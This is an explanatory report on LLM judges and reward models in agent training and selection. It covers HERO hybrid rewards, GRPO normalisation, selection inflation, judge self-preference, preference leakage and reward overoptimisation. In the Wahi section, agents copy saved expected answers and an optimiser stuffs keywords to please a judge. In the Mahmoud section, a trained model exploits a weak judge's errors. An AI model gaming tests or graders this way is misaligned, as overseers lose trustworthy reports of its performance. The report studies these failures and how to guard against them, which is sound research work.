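*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), a method designed for training on mathematics problems. HERO sorts runs into groups by their rule results and uses a reward model to rank the runs within each group. A judge that returns a number could replace the reward model.

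The model first writes several answers to one problem, and the rule marks each as right or wrong. HERO then takes the reward model's scores *s* and rescales them separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule fails the answer} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule passes it} \end{cases}$$

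The minimum and maximum come from answers with the same rule result, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Wrong answers end up between −α and α, and right answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the others. With 0.1, four runs might score as follows:

| Rule | Second scorer | Weighted sum, *w* = 2 | HERO |
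|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Pass | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Fail | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Fail | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

If the rule wrongly fails a good run, that run still can't outrank a passing run, but it can outrank other failing runs. A gate would give all failing runs the same score.

HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If σ is the standard deviation of its scores for one problem and σ̄ is the running average across problems, the weight is:

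$$w(\sigma) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

By default, the minimum weight is 0.5, the maximum is 2 and *k* is 5, so a problem with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. HERO multiplies every reward for the problem by this weight. Tao and colleagues reason that problems with wide variation are harder and more informative, though wide variation could also mean that the reward model scores them erratically.

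They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with training on the rule alone and on the reward model alone. The first figure in each cell is the average accuracy on four tests that a program can mark. The second is the average on two tests whose answers are hard for a program to check, so GPT-4o marked them against reference answers.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
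|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO came first in every cell, although its lead over the reward model was small when all the training problems were hard to check. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, its averages were 2.0 to 5.6 points higher than those of the better of the two alternatives. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference.

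Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum with three different weights. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4, about the same as the rule alone (61.0). HERO scored 69.4 without weighting problems and 73.2 with it, but the test has only 250 problems, so that 3.8-point difference could be chance. The weighted sum also put no limit on how far the reward model could outweigh the rule. A sum with scores from 0 to 1 and a weight below 1 ranks answers in the same order as HERO, and might have come closer to HERO's results.

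### Evidence from agents

HERO's results come from mathematics, where a run is a single answer and a good rule almost never passes a wrong answer. The closest test with agents is *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model to read a coding agent's whole trajectory and estimate the chance that the agent had fixed the bug. Adding this score to the unit-test result during training raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points over training with tests alone.

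Unit tests labelled the runs used to train the reward model and also measured the 3-point gain. The result shows that a graded score can help an agent pass more tests, but not that it improves anything the tests leave out, such as whether maintainers would want to merge the code.

The quality of the second scorer also matters. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several runs, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When each was used as the training reward, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that failed was worse at separating good runs from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores predicted the chance of success much less accurately. Before adding a judge's score to a training reward, a developer should therefore check the judge's scores on all kinds of runs, including near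 misses.

### Why a small weight does not protect training

Under GRPO, setting *w* to 0.1 does not keep the judge's influence on training small if every run in a group gets the same rule result.

Suppose four attempts at the flight change all pass the rule, and the judge gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At weight 1 the rewards are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and at weight 0.1 they are 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08. The differences are ten times smaller in the second case, but so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Subtracting the mean also removes the 1 that every run got from the rule. The judge alone therefore decides the update, and the weight has no effect:

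| Group | Advantages at *w* = 1 | Advantages at *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four pass | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| First two pass, last two fail | +0.63, +1.26, −1.26, −0.63 | +0.98, +1.02, −1.02, −0.98 |

In the mixed group, the smaller weight works as the developer intended, but tied groups are common. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time, all four attempts pass in about 66% of groups, and if it passes 10% of the time, all four fail just as often. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a small extra reward in groups whose answers all agree, and warns that answers can agree and still be wrong.

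HERO doesn't avoid this, because if all the answers to a problem pass, the division cancels β just as it cancels *w*. Tao and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the model learns nothing from a tied group with the rule alone. It is a benefit as long as the second scorer ranks tied runs well. HERO's weight for each problem multiplies every reward in the group, so the division would cancel it too unless a developer applies it after computing the advantages.

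*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that even a small extra reward can stop agents from completing tasks. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent earned 10 for completing a task, plus a bonus for predicting what it would observe next, which a program scored. The bonus could change a run's total reward by at most its weight, which was set to 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. At all three weights, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly, but their task success rate ended at 1% or less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the difference in reward came from the bonus, so this division magnified it. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to the level of training without the bonus.

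Wang's training program in that experiment compared individual steps instead of whole runs, which allows much larger advantages than the table shows. The experiment also didn't use a judge, but a judge's score could have the same effect if an agent can raise it without finishing the task.

Developers have at least three remedies. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three training algorithms by how they handle the standard deviation, and two of them suggest a fix:

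- Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. In the tied group at *w* = 0.1, the advantages then range only from −0.03 to +0.03. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved results when the rewards were noisy. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling, the model never learned the required output format.
- DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With a combined reward, the developer must look for ties in the rule results, because the judge's scores will nearly always differ. This also throws away the judge's opinion where the rule has nothing to add. In Wang's experiments it helped only partly, leaving a shortfall of 9.9 points.
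- GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. At *w* = 0.1, the tied group's advantages would range from about −0.13 to +0.13, compared with about 1 in either direction from the rule in a mixed group. A final rescaling across the whole batch keeps that proportion. In tool-calling tests with a small model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

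The division also limits the effect of a penalty on one run, however large the penalty is, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves. In a group of four, the formula given earlier can't produce an advantage below −1.73. As the penalty grows, the advantages of the other three runs all approach +0.58, including those of any runs that broke the same rule undetected.

This matters if a developer can thoroughly check only a sample of runs. The natural correction, a larger penalty to account for the unchecked violations, can fail to discourage them. In the paper's example, a group has four runs that exploit the tests and four that simply fail. The average push towards exploitation is +0.468 with no checks and −0.468 if the developer checks every run. With a sample and larger penalties it is +0.016, so training does nothing to discourage the exploit. The paper's solution is to check all the runs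 in a sampled group, compute how the checks change their advantages, and scale up that change instead of the penalty.

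## Selecting runs, prompts and models by judge score

Choosing the run, prompt or model with the highest judge score favours candidates the judge overrates. Part of the apparent gain is therefore judge error, and some of that error favours particular models.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose a candidate's judge score *S* is its quality *Q* plus the judge's error *E*. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 2.5. The quality to expect from a candidate with a given score is:

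$$\text{expected } Q = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, S$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner is about 1.25 better than average and the other 1.25 of its score is error. Selection still helped, since a random candidate would have had a quality of 0 on average, and a perfect judge would have found one at 1.77. But a developer who reports the winner's score as its quality reports twice the real gain.

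Testing on a limited number of tasks has the same effect, even with a perfect judge. Suppose 16 prompts for the airline agent are equally good, with a true success rate of 60%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 50 tasks. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 72% on average. On new tasks, it will average 60%.

The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. Consider a second judge that scores 99 runs in 100 perfectly and overrates the other by 10, perhaps because the agent convincingly claims to have checked everything. Its errors also have a standard deviation of about 1, and both judges' scores correlate with quality at about 0.71. Judged by that correlation, they are equally good, but they select very differently:

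| Number of candidates | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Trying 200 candidates instead of 16 gives a worse result with the second judge. With 16, the judge has an 85% chance of making no large error, in which case it picks the best run. With 200, it has an 87% chance of making at least one large error, in which case it picks a run that it scored wrongly.

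In general, the outcome depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail, meaning which produces extreme values more often. If both are normal, a score of 10 most likely combines a quality of 5 with an error of 5. But a quality of 5 or more occurs only once in about 3.5 million runs, so if an error of 10 occurs once in 1,000, a score of 10 nearly always means an ordinary run with a huge error. If errors are independent of quality and their tail stays this heavy however large the errors get, the winner's expected quality eventually falls back towards the average as the number of candidates grows.

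Most judges' scores have a maximum, which limits how large their errors can get. With enough candidates, several runs get the maximum score, and the selected run is only as good as a typical run with that score.

### Why a judge's passes are less reliable on hard tasks

That typical quality depends on the tasks. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones, and grades 1,000 runs:

| Good runs in the 1,000 | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Precision |
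|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. Its precision falls on harder tasks because there are fewer good runs to pass and more bad runs to pass by mistake.

This is a particular problem in *rejection fine-tuning*, where a developer runs an agent on many tasks, keeps the runs that a judge passes and trains a model to imitate them. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 runs on easy tasks, half of them good, and 1,000 on hard tasks, 1% of them good. The judge passes 608 runs, and 75% of those are good. But of the 108 runs it passes on hard tasks, 99 are failures. The model would learn mostly from bad examples on the tasks where it most needs to improve, and a developer who checked only the overall precision might not notice.

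Lù and colleagues' web-agent results fit this pattern. Their GPT-4o judge, which read the accessibility tree, had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena's basic office tasks and 63.0% on the longer tasks in WorkArena++. All 12 judges were less precise on WorkArena++. Longer runs are probably also harder to read, so the rarity of good runs may explain only part of the drop.

To reach 90% precision when 1% of runs are good, the judge would have to pass only about one bad run in 1,000. Requiring a pass from a second judge with the same error rates would raise precision from 8% to 45% only if the two judges' errors were independent. A person could instead read the 108 runs the judge passed and find nine of the ten good ones. At 12 minutes per run, this would take about 22 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 1,000 runs.

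### Judges that favour their own outputs

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs. Unlike the errors described so far, it depends on which model produced the run, so it can decide the result when an evaluator compares models and one of them is also the judge. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't show self-preference, because that answer may be the better one.

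Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them, and the researchers compared the place that a model gave its own answer with the average place from the other seven judges. A judge put its own answer 1.22 places higher on average, out of a possible seven. The published differences and win rates imply these average places for five of the models, where 1 is best:

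| Answers by | Place given by itself | Place given by the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers is much more likely to change a decision, because it ranked them near the top while the other judges ranked them in the middle.

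A judge can prefer its own answers even when it scores them lower than other judges do. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

A rubric made little difference to the judges' preference for their own answers, which averaged 1.26 places without one. The preference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so the study shows that judges disagree in a consistent direction but not which of them are right. A judge may favour its own answer because it has information that the others lack.

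The preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and never let a model judge its own output. The researchers compared how much support each family's answers got from different judges, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7. A simpler measure of bias had made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge almost neutral, but that measure correlated with answer quality at 0.95, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

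### Whether the preference is deserved

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned checkable instructions and hidden unit tests into yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. They then counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own code as about code from unrelated models.

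The mistakes behind that ratio were rare, since GPT-5 judged about 97% of all the coding criteria correctly. The tests that its own programs fail are also likely to be among the hardest to judge. Pombal and colleagues say the preference persists after they control for difficulty, but on the instruction-following tasks it was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) make this objection most strongly in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and may pick its own by guessing. To control for this, they took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge picked the replacement as often as it had picked its own answer, its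 earlier choices were no evidence of self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B picked its own losing answer with a probability of 28.3%, slightly lower than its probability of picking other models' losing answers. But Qwen2.5-72B picked its own losing answer with a probability of 54.1%, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control. That estimate comes from only 20 problems, and all the judges are older models.

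Judges' style preferences help reconcile these results. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed, so a judge's general preference for a style counts as self-preference if its own answers have that style. Much of that preference can cancel out in Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, which keeps the judge fixed.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that, when judging code, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, whereas the other two judges chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution included a docstring, a short description of what the code does, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. Its preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers gave all the code the same style.

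In a literature review, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as "real but small, heterogeneous and largely style-carried". It cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality; eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. The effect in GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than that summary suggests, so an evaluator can't assume that a new judge has little self-preference.

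The same candidate gains in selection whether a judge favours its own model or merely a style that the model happens to have. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, though, because hiding the models' names can't remove a preference for a style. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the preference shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

Hiding names is still worthwhile because labels alone can bias judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in blind judging. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whatever their real source. In *Value Leakage* (2026), all the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 but carried the names of four models. Every grader favoured answers carrying the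 stronger models' names, and agents from Anthropic and OpenAI showed some preference for the names of their own company's models.

There is less evidence on agents, and it is mixed. *GAUGE* (2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored task-oriented agents on a seven-point scale. The Claude judge gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This preference did not reduce the judges' agreement on how the agents ranked. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handle customer complaints, a job close to the airline agent's. Each judge favoured its own model family most, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'.

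However, *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes an agent that maintains documentation, found that a judge from the agent's own model family did not consistently favour the agent's output. The judge was more favourable than an outside panel on one question and less favourable on another.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different family if that model learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) name and measure this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models' answers against each other.

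The *preference leakage score* measures how much judges favor their own students. For each of two students, the researchers average the win rates it gets from its own teacher and from the other student's teacher. They subtract this average from the own teacher's rate and divide the difference by the average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If a student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other student's teacher, the average is 50% and that student's result is 10/50, or 20%.

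For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the link between the judge and the source of the training data became weaker:

| Link between the judge and the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs wrote it | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote it | 2.8% |

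The score of 23.6% when the judge wrote the data means a win rate of about 62% from the related judge and 38% from the other, if the two rates average 50%. But the scores were close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

The training method also mattered. The score was 5.2% instead of 23.6% when the large models only picked the better of two answers and the small models learned from those choices through direct preference optimization. Showing the small models a few of the large models' answers in the prompt had no positive effect.

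Judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to account for much of the preference here too.

Like Ansari and colleagues, Li and colleagues give the same answers to different judges, so a difference in answer quality can't explain the gap. But the measure can't establish which judge is right, and the models are from 2024. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a more recent study of models that read images, found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, probably because they inherited parts of its training data.

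This can easily happen by accident at the airline. If the developer uses Claude to write example conversations, trains a small open model on them and then uses Claude to choose among checkpoints, Claude may favour the checkpoint that imitates it most closely. Many developers don't disclose what they trained their models on, so an evaluator comparing commercial models may be unable to rule this out.

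### A loop that optimised against its judge

Automatic prompt optimisation runs selection in a loop. A language model proposes a change to a prompt, a scorer tests it, and the program keeps the version that scores better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One proposal replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the rating fields the program expected, so the program substituted a 3 for every rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program promoted the placeholder.

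Other loops found different weaknesses:

- Agents with file access found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 contract cases. Without tools or saved files, the pass rate was 68.1%.
- An optimiser found that a judge rewarded certain keywords and had the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.
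- A data error marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt.

One badly written case exposed the copied answers. The agents passed it by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

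Selection error also affected attempts to improve the code judge. Its ratings matched the labels exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune it, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the match on the remaining 39 was about 41%. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap. But people scored only 15 of the repositories and a model labelled the other 39, so the change of labeller may also explain part of it.

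Wahi tried six versions of the judge's instructions on the full set. Rewriting the rubric didn't help. Asking for the reasons before the score worked best, with 28 exact matches compared with 25 for the original instructions. Wahi treats this as the one change that worked, but picking the best of six versions could produce a three-repository gain by chance.

The current system runs program checks on each proposed prompt change before a language-model judge reviews it. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces the required output format. The judge can't overrule a rejection by these checks, and a change that passes them still needs the judge's approval. The system then tests the changed prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate falls.

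Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the reviewer had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases support testing a change instead of trusting a judge's opinion of it. The count is somewhat uncertain because it includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. In the two contract suites, a judge also decides whether each case passes, so judge error can affect the final test too.

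This is one author's account of production systems that outsiders can't inspect. All the models came from one family, and the suites had between 9 and 100 cases. In the largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 set aside. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but the 10.5-point gain amounts to only two cases. The account gives examples of what can go wrong but doesn't establish how often such failures happen.

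### Selecting with one judge and reporting with another scorer

A developer choosing a prompt or model for the airline can keep most of the benefit of selection without reporting its errors as progress:

1. Before testing any candidate, set aside tasks for the final report, and keep their results away from anyone who is choosing or editing candidates.
2. Apply the rule-based gates first. Count a missing or unreadable judge verdict as an error to investigate, never as an average score.
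3. Select with a judge that is unrelated to the candidates and to the models that wrote their training data.
4. Record how many candidates the judge compared, including rejected ones, since the expected inflation grows with that number.
5. Run the winner and the existing agent on the reserved tasks, and score both with something other than the selection judge.

An unrelated judge may not exist if the candidates come from every major developer. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and leaves out any judge from the same company as the model being scored. Each model is then scored by a slightly different panel, so leaving out a strict judge could raise a model's average. The evaluator can reduce this effect by having all the judges score the same set of outside answers, then adjusting for how strict each judge is.

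A panel that includes every judge is simpler but less effective against self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

The scorer for the final report might be a set of rules, human labels, outcome labels or a *reference judge*, which the developer uses only for checking and never to select or reward a run. The developer also has to keep the reserved tasks out of selection. If the developer dislikes the final result, tries another prompt and reports again on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of the selection set.

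Testing on fresh tasks removes any advantage an agent got by luck from the original task sample, but confirming a small gain takes many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65%, the developer needs nearly 1,500 runs of each agent on separate tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks can reduce that number.

A reference judge removes only the errors that it doesn't share with the selection judge. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 16 candidates scored 2.5 and had a quality of 1.25. If half the variance in the selection judge's error comes from mistakes that both judges make, the reference judge will score that winner at about 1.9 on average, which removes only half of the inflation. Adding more tasks won't remove the rest. The developer needs human or outcome labels on a random sample of the winner's runs to estimate what remains.

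## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores

Best-of-n selection picks from answers a model already gives, while training changes which answers it gives. Suppose a judge badly overrates a kind of answer that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts. A set of 16 candidates will include such an answer less than 2% of the time. In training, each time such an answer gets a high score, the update makes that kind of answer more likely. An overrated kind of answer that was too rare to appear in a labelled sample can therefore come to make up most of the model's output.

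To check whether a model is learning only to score well with the judge that supplies its reward, researchers score it with two judges throughout training. The training judge supplies the reward, and the reference judge only checks the results. The model has this problem if the training judge's scores keep rising and the reference judge's scores don't.

### The first careful measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured this with reward models instead of prompted judges. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored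 the results with the gold model.

The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold scores followed these formulas:

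$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the small model's errors offset that rise. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 16 gives a gold score of 0.90, the best of 150 gives the maximum of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still fitted for up to 60,000.

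The fall in the gold score is surprising because, in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a higher score still meant higher quality, even though half of the winner's lead was judge error. Gao and colleagues prove that a higher score means higher quality whenever quality is normally distributed and the errors are independent of it and either normal or bounded. Since the gold score fell, their reward models must have had other kinds of errors, such as rare large ones or ones that the language model had learned to cause.

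Bigger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let the model move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves further from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

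### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI ran a similar test with LLM judges and rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and every criterion had a positive weight, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge credited.

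In each subject, they ran the training twice, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and kept everything else the same. GPT-OSS-120B agreed much more often than GPT-4o mini with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

A rising reward can mix real improvement with exploitation of the judge's mistakes. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the model had just learned to get credit for. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions per subject. For question *i* and criterion *k* at checkpoint *t*, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel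 rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}\, J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

Suppose the airline's judge newly credits an agent with stating the fare difference (weight 2), charging the right card (weight 1) and getting an explicit yes (weight 4). If all three panel members reject only the credit for the explicit yes, the exploitation rate is 4/7, or 57%.

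| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The panel's score for that model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

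A judge makes mistakes even before a model is trained on its scores. In medicine, the published error rates imply that roughly a third of the credit GPT-4o mini gave the untrained model was wrong, as was roughly a sixth of the credit GPT-OSS-120B gave. The evidence of exploitation is therefore the rise from 39% to 65%, not the starting level. Mahmoud and colleagues take the strong judge's 15–21% to mean that some hacking remained, but a flat rate at about that level could equally be ordinary error.

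They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, did the marking. The scores out of 100 were:

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

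With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the paper's scores (the paper says a quarter). With the strong judge, it levelled off after step 350. Even the model trained with the weak judge finished above where it started, so by this measure a developer who trained on GPT-4o mini's scores would have improved the model, and would have improved it more by stopping at step 200. The training judge's score could not have been used to decide when to stop, because in every run it peaked at or next to the last checkpoint.

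### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They sorted these into three kinds of error, shown here with examples from the airline:

| Error | Share of cases | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The agent must state the fare difference and the card, and states only the fare difference |
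| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The customer must accept the change, and the judge infers this from her friendly tone |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The agent must explain the rule for basic economy, and makes a general remark about fares |

GPT-5.4 described each case and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the shares are approximate. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions barely changed during training. The model learned to write more of the answers that triggered the judge's existing errors, rather than discovering a new weakness. Peng and colleagues had already found the first error, credit for partial evidence, in judges that no model was being trained against.

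### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge would reward only what the rubric lists. To see what the rubrics had missed, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. The three panel members chose between each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The published counts, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.) Without the rubric, they also scored each answer from 1 to 7:

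| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
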